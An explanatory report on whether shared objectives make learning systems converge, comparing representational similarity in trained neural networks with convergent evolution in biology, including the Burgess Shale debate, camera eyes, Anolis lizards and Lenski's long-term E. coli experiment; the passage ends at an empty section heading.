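# Do shared objectives make different learning systems converge?

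## What does it mean for different systems to converge?

Convergence is similarity that systems develop independently, without inheriting it from a common source. Biologists use the word when distantly related animals evolve the same trait, and machine-learning researchers use it when separately trained neural networks turn out alike. In both fields, a shared goal may not fully explain the similarity, although it is the obvious explanation. Two very different systems shaped by the same goal might work in the same way, or they might only succeed equally well.

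Two lineages can adapt to the same way of life with different anatomy. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, illustrate this with woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a nocturnal lemur from Madagascar, where there are no woodpeckers. Both animals eat insect grubs that live inside wood, so they have to find the grubs, dig through the wood and pull them out. A woodpecker uses its beak and a long tongue. An aye-aye taps the bark with a very thin middle finger, apparently listening for grubs, then gnaws a hole and reaches in with the same finger. That finger turns on a ball-and-socket joint and taps about ten times a second, according to *Alcohol discrimination and preferences in two species of nectar-feeding primate*. Neither lineage started with the body part that the other adapted, since birds have no fingers and primates have no beaks.

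Whether the two have converged depends on what we compare, and a few terms help to distinguish the comparisons. An *objective* is the quantity that a process of learning or selection pushes upward or downward, such as reproductive fitness, reward or prediction error. The system need not want its objective or know about it. A *learning system* is anything that an objective changes over time, including a lineage of woodpeckers, a brain or a neural network in training. Its *substrate* is its material and its way of changing, for example genes under mutation. A *strategy* is the pattern of behaviour by which the system achieves the objective. A *representation* is the internal activity with which the system encodes an input, such as the activity in an aye-aye's brain when a tap sounds hollow, which nobody can see by watching its finger.

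Instrumental convergence, as Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is the separate idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same subgoals useful, such as staying alive or gathering resources. In this report, the systems share an objective, and the open question is what else about them becomes similar.

### How a neural network learns and represents

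An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixel values of a photograph into a score for each possible label. The numbers pass through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. Training usually starts from random weights. The network produces an output for an example, a formula measures the error (the *loss*), and a procedure called gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network produces good outputs.

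The layers between a network's input and output are its *hidden layers*. In ordinary training, the loss depends on them only through the output, so the objective doesn't specify what their units should compute. If the hidden layers of two networks nevertheless compute the same thing, that needs an explanation.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a hidden layer's representation as a table of activity with one row for each input and one column for each unit. Comparing two tables number by number reveals little, because the order of the units is arbitrary and one network may use many units to represent what another represents with a few. The distances and angles between rows are more useful, because reordering the units or rotating the whole table does not change them.

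Take a layer with two units that responds to photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck with (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). A second network responds to the same photographs with (0, 1), (−0.28, 0.96) and (−1, 0). No number matches its counterpart. But multiply two rows from the same network unit by unit, add up the products, and both networks give the same similarities:

| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
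| **cat** | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| **dog** | 0.96 | 1 | 0.28 |
| **truck** | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

Both networks put the dog close to the cat and far from the truck, but one layout is rotated 90 degrees from the other. If *R* is the table of activity, *RRᵀ* is the table of pairwise similarities. A rotation *Q* changes *R* to *RQ* but leaves the similarities unchanged, since (*RQ*)(*RQ*)ᵀ = *RQQᵀRᵀ* = *RRᵀ* because *QQᵀ* is the identity. In real networks, the match is only approximate. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes separately trained networks that share much of their relational structure while their raw coordinates differ. Measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) score how closely two similarity tables match, from 0 to 1.

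### Four levels of agreement

Two systems can match in performance, behaviour, the information they hold or mechanism. Performance is the score on the objective. Behaviour is what the system does in each case, including cases that the objective never scored. The information a system holds is what an observer could read out of its internal activity. Mechanism is how the system gets from input to output, including what each part does and what would change if that part were missing.

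The woodpecker and the aye-aye both get grubs out of wood, so their performance roughly agrees. Their behaviour also matches when described coarsely as finding, digging and extracting, but not when the description includes the aye-aye's gnawing. Both presumably have some information about where the grub is, though their mechanisms plainly differ. The level of detail matters in the laboratory too. Blount and colleagues report that evolution experiments look repeatable when researchers compare which genes changed, and much less so when they compare the exact mutations.

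Neural networks allow cleaner comparisons. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks with identical starting weights to recognise handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then received the same further training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of individual images. Their hidden layers also differed by 0.139, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement.

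The hidden layers of networks trained in the two orders held nearly the same information. Mutlu froze the networks at the end of the shared training and trained a new classifier on each network's hidden activity. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers' average accuracy differed by only 0.09 points between the two training orders. With 50 examples the gap was 0.58 points, so one arrangement of the information was slightly easier for a classifier to use when labels were scarce. The networks were tiny, the task was easy and the differences were modest, but networks that performed equally well still behaved differently and arranged nearly the same information in different ways.

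A system can also contain information that has little effect on its output. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on one model's hidden activity to predict whether that model would answer correctly, and then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they deleted the part of the activity that the probe relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed, depending on the procedure. This is weak evidence about the models, because the probe beat guessing by only about three points and so there was little shared information to delete. It still illustrates why decoding information from a system does not show that the system uses it.

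Similar internal activity also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because two systems can score high on similarity without having identical mechanisms. Usama and Chang found more similar activity between models on problems where their answers differed (a CKA of 0.951) than where they agreed (0.906). Similarity can rise at one level while it falls at another. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in from one moment to the next, and stopped training those on the same task at comparable losses. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar activity over time but less similar weights.

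### Peaks, solution sets and contingency

Biologists picture the relation between designs and an objective as a *fitness landscape*. Every possible design is a point on a map, and the height at that point is how well the design meets the objective. Selection tends to push a population uphill, while mutation and chance scatter it. Blount and colleagues explain that on a smooth landscape with one peak, selection eventually drives the population to that peak. On a rugged landscape with several peaks, the outcome depends more on where the population began. The picture is simplified, since real genomes vary in too many dimensions to draw, but it also applies to neural networks, where researchers usually turn it upside down and look for valleys of low loss.

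A toy organism with two genes, each in state 0 or 1, shows the difference between a fitness landscape with one peak and one with two. Let fitness be 1.0 for 00, 1.1 for 01 and 10, and 1.2 for 11. Every mutation that raises fitness leads towards 11, so there is one peak. Now suppose the genes work only as a matched pair, so that 00 and 11 both have fitness 1.2 while 01 and 10 have 1.0. This landscape has two peaks of equal height, and a population on either one tends to stay there because any single mutation lowers fitness.

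All the designs that meet an objective equally well form its *solution set*. For the matched pair, the set is 00 and 11, and fitness alone does not determine which one a population reaches. Suppose mutations from 0 to 1 happen three times as often as mutations from 1 to 0. Populations that start at 01 will then reach 11 in about three runs out of four. A tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that are equally good is an *inductive bias*. Larger solution sets also occur in practice. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned one task under one loss function and ended with several distinct internal structures.

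*Contingency* is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone differently. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that contingency is central to evolution in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, which compares the history of life to a tape that could be rewound and replayed. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, came to argue nearly the opposite. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty noted that Gould used the term for two different claims, which Beatty calls the unpredictability version and the causal-dependence version.

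Unpredictability means that identical starting points in identical environments can lead to different outcomes. In the matched-pair landscape, populations that all start at 01 finish at 00 or 11, depending on which mutation happens to spread first. Causal dependence means that the outcome depends on a particular past. A population that starts at 00 stays there, as does one that starts at 11, so the end state gives some evidence of the starting point. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position gives no evidence of where it started. The bowl is the one-peak landscape upside down. Whales are less like the marble. They lack legs, as fish do, and the reason is clear enough, but they still have rudimentary pelvic bones from their four-legged ancestors.

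Blount and colleagues treat the two versions as aspects of one property, path dependence, but each version requires a different experiment. One experiment restarts evolution from the same point, and the other puts populations with different histories into the same environment. Gould sometimes described a replay from an identical start and sometimes a replay after a slight change to the past. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, Beatty prefers the identical start, because changing the past by hand leaves out how the first small difference would arise by chance.

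### Rival causes of similarity

When two systems turn out alike, a shared objective is only one possible cause. They may have learned from the same data, or they may share a design, such as a network architecture or a vertebrate body plan. The similarity may also come from shared ancestry, meaning that both systems got it from a common source. For animals, that source is a common ancestor. For networks, it could be a common set of starting weights or a teacher model that both imitated. A training set or a blueprint also counts as shared ancestry if both systems took it from the same place.

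Data is a serious alternative to shared objectives as an explanation for convergence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects cases in which networks with different objectives, or even different kinds of input, learned similar representations. It raises the possibility that a trained network's internal structure mainly reflects the structure of its data. If so, two networks could match because their data reflects the same world, and their objectives would matter much less.

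Learning systems can resemble each other because of their design, even before training. In one comparison by Usama and Chang, language models with random, untrained weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612. A high score between trained models is therefore little evidence that training made them converge unless untrained models have been measured too. Biologists face a similar problem in explaining resemblance. The aye-aye's teeth are so like a rodent's that early naturalists classified it as a rodent, and *Convergent evolution in the Euarchontoglires* notes that such convergence may reflect adaptation to a similar environment or a constraint on the forms bodies can take.

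The causes of similarity also tend to vary together. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found, using CKA, that architecture type predicted similarity better than training organisation or data source did, although a second measure did not separate the groups. The comparison could not isolate the effect of architecture, because models of different types also tend to have different objectives and data.

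A fair test of whether a shared objective makes systems similar has to keep the objective fixed while varying the data, the design and the starting point. If the similarity survives, those factors are unlikely to explain it. The test also needs the reverse comparison, which changes only the objective. If the systems remain just as similar, the objective was not responsible. Mutlu's experiment varied only the order of early training, so it can show whether that order has a lasting effect. It cannot show how much of the remaining similarity came from the objective, because the paired networks also shared their starting weights, architecture and final data. The woodpecker and the aye-aye differ in far more ways than those networks, but the reverse comparison is impossible for them because nobody can rerun their evolution with a different objective.

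## Does convergent evolution show that selection forces outcomes?

Many lineages have evolved eyes and wings separately, from different starting points. Gould and Conway Morris knew the same fossils well but disagreed about whether this shows that selection would produce similar results again and that the living world had to turn out roughly as it has.

### Gould's argument from the Burgess Shale

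The Burgess Shale, a quarry in the Canadian Rockies, preserves soft-bodied animals that lived a little over 500 million years ago, soon after animals with hard parts first appear in the fossil record. Gould's *Wonderful Life* starts from how different these animals were from one another. By his count, they included more than twenty basic designs of arthropod (the group that now includes insects, spiders and crabs), which later dwindled to four. Perhaps fifteen other animals had anatomies odd enough to be classed as separate phyla, the broadest divisions of animal life. No new phylum has appeared since, so whatever determined which designs survived also determined which designs all later selection could modify.

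If the survivors had better bodies, the same ones would survive every replay. Gould doubted that they did, because he thought nobody examining the living animals could have predicted which would survive. The design of *Marrella*, the most common Burgess arthropod, disappeared, while that of the rare *Sanctacaris* lasted. He proposed that selection fits animals to ordinary conditions, but a mass extinction changes those conditions abruptly, and a species may then survive because of a feature that evolved for some other use. If ten designs out of a hundred survive by luck, there are 100!/(10! × 90!), or about 17 trillion, possible sets of survivors, and each would lead to a different history.

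Two groups of marine worms illustrate his point. Polychaetes and priapulids had about the same number of genera in the Burgess Shale, and priapulids were much more abundant. Today there are some 8,000 species of polychaete and only about fifteen of priapulid, all in harsh or marginal places. Polychaetes may have done better because they evolved jaws, but jaws appeared about fifty million years after the Burgess Shale, and an observer at that time would have had no reason to expect them.

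The book's closest example of a real replay involves large predators. After the dinosaurs died out, giant ground birds such as *Diatryma* lived alongside small mammals in Europe and North America, and the mammals eventually replaced them as the main predators. In South America, then an island, a different family of giant birds did at least as well as the mammals. The example is weaker than it looked in 1989, since later chemical and anatomical studies suggest that *Diatryma* ate plants. It also shows convergence, because the two bird lineages were not closely related but evolved the same massive head and short neck.

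Gould accepted that physics limits what can evolve. He thought the origin of life "virtually inevitable" and expected mobile animals to have matching left and right sides. But he held that physical law sets only broad limits, and that the things people want explained, such as why vertebrates or primates exist, are details within those limits. His view is therefore compatible with many swimming animals having independently evolved streamlined bodies.

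Later work weakened Gould's first premise. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that biologists now place many of the odd Burgess animals on early branches leading to modern groups, which implies a narrower range of early animals. They think this weakens the opposing view, that better designs won a fair contest, at least as much as it weakens Gould's, because such a contest requires plenty of competing designs.

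### Conway Morris's argument from repetition

Conway Morris had done much of the detailed work on the Burgess fossils and, as Rolston noted in *Inevitable Humans* (2005), drew the "exact reverse" of Gould's conclusions from it. In *Evolution* (2010), he argued that few designs work, so lineages that start far apart keep arriving at the same ones. His main evidence is that convergence occurs at every level of life, from molecules to social behaviour.

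One objection is that each convergence depends on an earlier accident. Once there were theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend, something like a bird may have been likely, but perhaps theropods themselves were a fluke. Conway Morris replies that flight evolved at least twice among theropods, and conceivably four times, and that other reptiles had already evolved bodies like those of dinosaurs. In the Triassic period, a reptile called *Effigia* closely resembled theropods without being one. Other Triassic reptiles looked so much like armoured or large predatory dinosaurs that palaeontologists mistook some of them for dinosaurs. On this view, a different early history would still have led to something like a dinosaur, and then to something like a bird.

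A chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Twenty steps that each have a 90% chance will all happen only about 12% of the time. The argument is better when many routes lead to the same design, because losing one of them then matters little. Conway Morris defends this version.

Conway Morris's best examples are therefore those involving the most distantly related lineages. Bacteria and archaea, microbes that separated very early in the history of life, independently evolved rotating flagellar motors. Some bacteria enclose enzymes in many-sided protein compartments built from six-sided tiles, much like the coats of viruses. His frog example is less persuasive. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling forms, and even their tadpoles are alike. Asia has no counterpart to Madagascar's poisonous frogs, but he finds one in tropical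 America. That convergence is real, but counting it in place of the missing Asian match would understate how often convergence fails to occur.

According to Powell and Mariscal, repetition supports Conway Morris's larger claim only if three conditions hold. The same design problems must arise throughout the history of life, they must have few solutions, and selection must be able to reach those solutions from very different starting points. On a fitness landscape, that means few peaks, with an uphill path from almost anywhere. The next three cases differ mainly in how well they support the third condition.

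### Camera eyes

Vertebrates, octopuses and squid all have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells, the retina. Their last common ancestor probably had no complex eye, so vertebrates probably evolved camera eyes separately from octopuses and squid. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, cites a tally of at least 49 animal lineages that independently evolved light-detecting organs. These organs fall into six types, each of which evolved at least five times. Much of this repetition is due to optics, since there may be only a few ways to form a sharp image.

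Vertebrate and octopus camera eyes are built differently. In a vertebrate, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap that creates a blind spot. In an octopus, the fibres leave from behind the retina, so there is no gap. Orgogozo notes that no vertebrate is known to have evolved the octopus arrangement. Instead, vertebrates evolved neural processing that makes up for the missing part of the image. The two eyes converged on similar optics and roughly similar performance, but their wiring still reflects their different ancestry.

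The two lineages also share some of the genes and cell types used to build eyes. Animals as different as vertebrates and arthropods start building eyes with versions of the same gene, *Pax-6*, and the main types of light-sensitive cell are older than the split between vertebrates and molluscs. Gould later took the shared gene as a sign that eyes did not evolve fully independently. Powell and Mariscal disagree, because experiments that manipulate the gene suggest that it triggers eye development without determining the arrangement of lens and retina, which is what converged. They leave open whether light-sensitive cells would evolve again if life restarted, but they consider complex eyes a robust outcome once those cells exist, and this is among the best evidence for Conway Morris's view.

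### Anolis lizards

Caribbean *Anolis* lizards resemble one another more closely than the two kinds of eye do. Species that live on tree trunks near the ground have long legs, those that live on twigs have short ones, and other body types go with other parts of the vegetation. Biologists recognise six types on the four largest islands. Cuba and Hispaniola have all six, Puerto Rico has five and Jamaica has four. The types mostly evolved separately on each island, so the long-legged species on one island are not especially close relatives of those on another.

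Selection is very probably the cause of the convergence. Blount and colleagues cite a field experiment in which lizards that had to use narrow perches evolved shorter limbs. In *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint*, Losos argues more generally that species in similar selective environments often converge because of natural selection. Losos and Beatty have both treated the lizards as evidence against Gould.

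Powell and Mariscal reject that last step. The islands are separate, but their lizards began with nearly the same body and the same way of developing. That shared start may explain the repetition as much as the shared habitats do, and Gould never denied that similar animals would adapt in similar ways. An earlier dissertation on the same dispute, *Reading the Book of Life*, goes further and argues that much of this supposed counter-evidence favours Gould. That seems too strong for *Anolis*, because Gould's view allows the repetition but hardly requires it. The lizards show that selection can repeat itself in detail from a common start, but not what it would do from a different one.

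### Bird and mammal brains

Crows and parrots make tools, remember where they hid food and solve problems once thought to need an ape's brain. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. In mammals, much of this ability depends on the neocortex, a sheet of six cell layers. Birds lack this sheet and use other parts of the pallium, the upper forebrain region that also gives rise to the neocortex. Much of the bird pallium consists of clusters of cells.

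The wiring of bird and mammal brains is more alike than their anatomy. In 2020 Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls and found small circuits arranged in columns, repeated across the sensory parts of the pallium and linked by long sideways connections. The mammalian neocortex is arranged similarly. But a map of the adult brain cannot show whether birds and mammals inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

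Three studies published together in *Science* in 2025 addressed that question by examining cell types and development. Zaremba and colleagues compared gene activity in individual cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other cells, matched across the groups, as did the excitatory neurons of the hippocampal region, which is important for memory. These cell types were probably inherited from a common ancestor. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had diverged, although one bird region, the mesopallium, still resembled the deep layers of the neocortex. Hecker and colleagues compared the DNA sequences that switch genes on in each cell type and found much the same pattern.

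Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the sensory circuits as they formed in chick, gecko and mouse embryos. Neurons with equivalent positions in the finished circuit arose at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, so they concluded that birds and mammals had evolved the circuits separately. This is good but not decisive evidence, because the way an inherited structure develops can also change over 300 million years. Similar gene activity doesn't prove common descent either. Zaremba and colleagues found two regions within the chicken brain whose gene activity starts out different and becomes more alike late in development.

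On present evidence, birds and mammals inherited the pallium and many of its cell types, and probably evolved the advanced sensory circuits independently. Complex cognition is therefore weaker evidence than the eye that selection forces outcomes. Two lineages built on much of the same inherited equipment, while many others that inherited a pallium developed much less complex cognition. The selection pressure is also less clear, because an eye has to form an image, but nobody has a comparably exact account of why selection favoured intelligence in crows and apes.

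### The missing count

Adding more cases to the list would not settle the argument. Blount and colleagues illustrate why with sabre teeth, which evolved at least three times within the Carnivora (the order of cats and dogs), once in an extinct group called creodonts and once among South American marsupials. That makes at least five successes, but the number of failures is unknown. Five successes in six cases would suggest that selection more or less forces the outcome, while five in five hundred would suggest that it rarely happens. One can just as easily list adaptations that evolved only once, such as those of elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus.

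To find lineages that failed to converge, biologists would need to know which lineages faced the same conditions, but they usually work out those conditions after seeing the outcomes. Orgogozo gives the example of white animals in snowy places, which seem clearly to have been selected for camouflage. The snow flea also lives on snow, but it is black, perhaps because it needs the warmth and has no predators to hide from. That explanation may be right, but biologists could dismiss almost any failure to converge in the same way, by saying that the conditions were different.

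Insecticide resistance in mosquitoes is a rare example in which researchers recorded the species that did not converge as well as those that did. Orgogozo reports that five species became resistant through a change from glycine to serine at one position in an enzyme, and twelve other species did not. In the five, the DNA letters for glycine were GGC, and a single mutation to AGC gives serine. In the twelve, they were GGA or GGG, which are two mutations away from serine. All three sequences produce the same protein, so the difference had no effect on the enzyme before the insecticide arrived, but it then affected which species could get the serine change with a single mutation. The outcome therefore depended on a very small contingency, even though the trait was under strong selection.

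Even successful examples of convergence depend on how finely someone describes the outcome. Mosquitoes have also become resistant at least seven times by copying a different gene, so resistance is more repeatable than any one way of achieving it. The same is true of whole bodies. The palaeontologist George McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers on Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Powell and Mariscal reply that if this means only that they would be streamlined, Gould would probably have agreed. If it means that they would resemble sharks in other ways, the evidence comes entirely from vertebrates. Squid are also streamlined but otherwise look very little like sharks.

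### Repeated genes and independent origins

The same genes often change in separate lineages. Orgogozo examined a catalogue of 1,008 cases in which researchers had linked a difference in form, physiology or behaviour to a particular gene in animals, plants or yeasts. In 611 of the cases, or about 61%, the gene was one of a set of 111. Changes in the gene *oca2*, for example, caused loss of pigment in both cave fish and humans.

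The 61% is not a probability, as Orgogozo notes. Researchers tend to look first at genes that have already explained a similar trait, and the catalogue leaves out cases where those genes turn out not to be involved. Studies that examine a whole set of populations are more informative. For example, nine of 13 stickleback populations with reduced pelvic fins had independently lost DNA from the same short stretch that controls the gene *Pitx1*.

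More than 100 genes can affect the pattern of hairs on a fruit fly, yet in two species the pattern evolved through changes to the same one, *shavenbaby*. If a hundred genes were equally likely to be involved, two species would share one by chance about 1% of the time. But genes are not equally likely to be involved. Natural evolution seems to favour mutations with few side effects, and which genes can supply those depends on how the animal's development is already organised. Selection and inheritance therefore both contribute to this kind of repetition. Consistent with this, close relatives are more likely than distant ones to evolve a trait through the same gene.

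Some genetic matches between species are accidental. Allard and Kumar's *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* describes a search for shared protein changes in bats and toothed whales that navigate by echo, which reported signs of convergence at more than 200 places in the genome. Other researchers got similar results with the same method when they grouped echolocating bats with cows, which do not echolocate. A few hearing genes still look like genuine cases of convergence, notably the one for prestin, a protein essential for hearing high frequencies. Other traits converge in function but not in genetic sequence. For example, many birds that live at high altitude have haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly, mostly because of mutations that differ from species to species.

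In plants, the causes of convergence can be hard to separate. C4 photosynthesis, an efficient way of capturing carbon dioxide, has evolved at least 61 times. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, attribute this to selection because the plants evolved it using different enzymes and leaf structures. Caffeine is scattered among flowering plants partly because lineages kept different members of one gene family, and the genes each lineage kept limited how it could make caffeine. Mutations that spread by chance can also produce similarity. Scossa and colleagues object that research on convergence in plant chemistry credits selection almost exclusively, when the causes usually act together.

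Powell and Mariscal propose sorting cases of convergence by cause. They call a case "Gouldian repetition" when selection acts again on inherited developmental machinery that could easily have been different, and "true convergence" otherwise. By this standard, a raw count of convergences is little evidence that selection forces outcomes. Flowers specialised for beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but neither trait would exist in a world without beetles and ants. A few convergences between distant groups are better evidence, provided that the trait is specific, the groups' developmental machinery is independent and the conditions that favour the trait are common.

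This improves on counting cases, and it explains why the eye is stronger evidence than *Anolis*. But to call something a Gouldian repetition, one must know that the inherited machinery could easily have been different, which is a large part of what Gould and Conway Morris disagree about. Powell and Mariscal acknowledge that nobody knows whether this is true of light-sensitive cells.

### Where convergence failed

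New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and nothing very like them evolved there. Blount and colleagues list the animals that evolved instead: kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and wrens, giant snails, and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. Australia's marsupials, by contrast, include counterparts of wolves, anteaters, flying squirrels and other placental mammals, thirteen types in all according to Orgogozo. Marsupials began with a mammal's body, as placentals did, while most of New Zealand's large land animals began with a bird's. The contrast is what one would expect if the starting point matters a great deal, although the two places also differ in climate and size, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

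A defender of Conway Morris can say that different animals filled the same roles even if their bodies differed. Moas browsed on plants as deer do, and the aye-aye uses a finger to get grubs out of wood, as a woodpecker uses its beak. This is a fair reply, but it describes the outcomes more coarsely, and Gould had little objection to convergence at that level. Another reply is that failures to converge are local. When only one of twelve laboratory populations of bacteria evolved to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, Conway Morris answered that most other microbes can already use citrate, and called the contingency real but "of only parochial relevance". This reply works for traits that are common elsewhere, but not for those of elephants.

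One remaining reply is that selection could not reach a good design, because no series of useful small changes led from birds to something mammal-like. This concedes most of Gould's argument, since the outcome then depended on which animals happened to arrive. The other reply, that selection needs more time, is stronger. Orgogozo suggests that a roundabout path may eventually open, so an event that is unlikely over a short period becomes likely over a long one. But nobody can say how long is long enough. Vertebrates have had camera eyes for hundreds of millions of years and still have the blind spot.

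## What happens when bacteria evolve again from the same start?

Biologists can grow copies of one bacterial population in identical flasks and count how many evolve a given trait, so they see the failures to converge as well as the successes. They can also freeze live bacteria and revive them years later to rerun evolution from an earlier point. Microbiologists now regularly perform, on a very small scale, the replay of evolution that Gould thought nobody could carry out.

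Blount and colleagues distinguish two ways to replay evolution. A *parallel replay* tests what Beatty calls unpredictability. Identical populations evolve side by side under identical conditions, so any differences must come from chance, mainly from which mutations arise and in what order. An *analytic replay* tests whether a trait's evolution depended causally on a particular past. Researchers take a population that has already evolved the trait, thaw samples from several dates in its past, and let each one evolve again. If the trait returns equally often from every date, the population's earlier history probably made no difference to it. If it returns only from later samples, something that happened between the earlier and later dates made it more likely.

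### Lenski's twelve flasks

The best-studied parallel replay is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply about 100-fold on a small amount of glucose. Each transfer carries over about 3 million cells, according to Blount in American Scientist (2017). The daily growth amounts to about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so 500 generations take about 75 days. The researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. No new bacteria arrive and the cells do not have sex, so all new variation comes from mutation.

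The experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and returned to Michigan State University in 2025. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the generation count restarted at 82,000 on 10 September 2025 and the laboratory froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. Without interruptions, the populations should reach 85,000 generations around the end of 2026.

Researchers measure fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with the ancestor, letting them compete for a day and counting both types before and after. A harmless genetic marker makes one type grow into red colonies and the other into white ones. If the evolved cells increase from *E*₀ to *E*₁ and the ancestral cells from *A*₀ to *A*₁, relative fitness is ln(*E*₁/*E*₀) / ln(*A*₁/*A*₀). For example, if the evolved cells multiply 150-fold and the ancestors 50-fold, relative fitness is 5.01/3.91, or 1.28, which means the evolved cells doubled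 1.28 times as often.

### How far the flasks agree

All 12 populations are much fitter than their ancestor. They improved quickly at first and then more slowly, and by 60,000 generations their fitness was very similar but not identical. Blount and colleagues take the small, persistent gaps as a sign that the populations are climbing different fitness peaks. None seems to have reached its peak. Williams reported in *Constant Evolution* in 2015 that fitness was still rising, as Lenski's group had predicted two years earlier. The populations' similar fitness is therefore weaker evidence that they are heading for the same endpoint than it would be if they had stopped improving.

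The cells have also changed in parallel. They are all larger than the ancestor and grow faster on glucose. The ancestor took about an hour to start growing in fresh broth, while the evolved bacteria start almost at once, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). All the populations also evolved changes in how tightly their DNA is coiled.

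The populations are less alike at the genetic level. Beneficial mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, sometimes in all 12 populations, but the exact DNA changes are rarely the same. Only six populations evolved defects in DNA repair that greatly raised their mutation rates. An exact repeat can still happen. In 2024 Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers in Barrick's laboratory, found red colonies in a population that should have produced only white ones. Sequencing showed that one DNA letter in the marker gene had changed back to its earlier state, the first such reversal in the experiment. The mutation has no effect on fitness in the flasks, so it probably spread because it was in the same cells as a beneficial one.

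The populations differ most visibly in conditions they did not evolve in. Bacteria that compete about equally well for glucose vary considerably when researchers grow them on other foods. Similarly, Mutlu's digit-reading networks were equally accurate but classified some images differently. In both cases, optimizing for the objective moved the systems towards the same score without removing other differences.

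Many of the populations have also split into two or more types of bacteria that live together. In *Rediversification following ecotype isolation reveals hidden adaptive potential* (2024), Ascensao, Denk and colleagues removed one type from such pairs and let the other evolve alone. The remaining type consistently split into two again, even when the starting bacteria were sampled more than 30,000 generations apart. The replacement grew much like the missing type but differed in how it responded to running out of food and how well it survived. The split into two types was therefore more repeatable than the way the types coexisted.

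The 12 populations share an ancestor, a food supply and a routine as well as an objective, and any of these could have made them alike. One experiment comes close to changing the objective alone. Van Raay, Stolyar and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution with private resources reverses some changes from long-term evolution with public resources*, took bacteria from the long-term experiment and grew them in separate droplets of broth surrounded by oil. In a flask, a cell that is slow to take up glucose loses it to its neighbours. In a droplet, selection favoured bacteria that made more cells from the food available. Many lines evolved slower glucose uptake and smaller cells. The droplets changed more than the objective, but the result suggests that the large cells in the flasks are a response to competition for glucose rather than something *E. coli* would have evolved anyway.

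### The population that ate citrate

The flasks have always contained a second possible food, citrate. About 10 micromolar is enough to help the bacteria take up iron, but the broth contains 1,700 micromolar, compared with 139 of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the excess to a 1950 recipe for isolating mutants with penicillin, which later laboratories copied without reducing the citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so most of the potential food in the flasks went unused.

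In January 2003, one of the 12 flasks was much cloudier than the others because its bacteria had evolved to eat citrate. The ability had first appeared after about 31,000 generations, and cells that used it fully had taken over by generation 33,000. As of early 2025, no other population had evolved it, despite having had far longer to do so.

The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or several mutations, some of which had to come first. Blount and colleagues tested these explanations with the first analytic replays, in which they revived clones from 16 points in the population's history and reran evolution thousands of times. The trait returned only rarely, and only from clones dating from generation 20,000 or later. A single rare mutation should have been about as likely from any starting point, so the result favours the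 explanation with several mutations. A *potentiating* mutation, one that makes a later trait more likely, had probably occurred by generation 20,000.

In the successful lineage, the trait finally appeared when a copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA containing the gene *citT*. This gene codes for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but in *E. coli* it is normally active only without oxygen. The error placed the second copy next to a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present, which let the cell use a little of the citrate. The protein exports a compound such as succinate for each citrate it imports, so the cell soon runs short of compounds to exchange. A later mutation activated another gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings the succinate back in. With both changes, the bacteria could use all the citrate in the broth.

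### Why it took 31,000 generations

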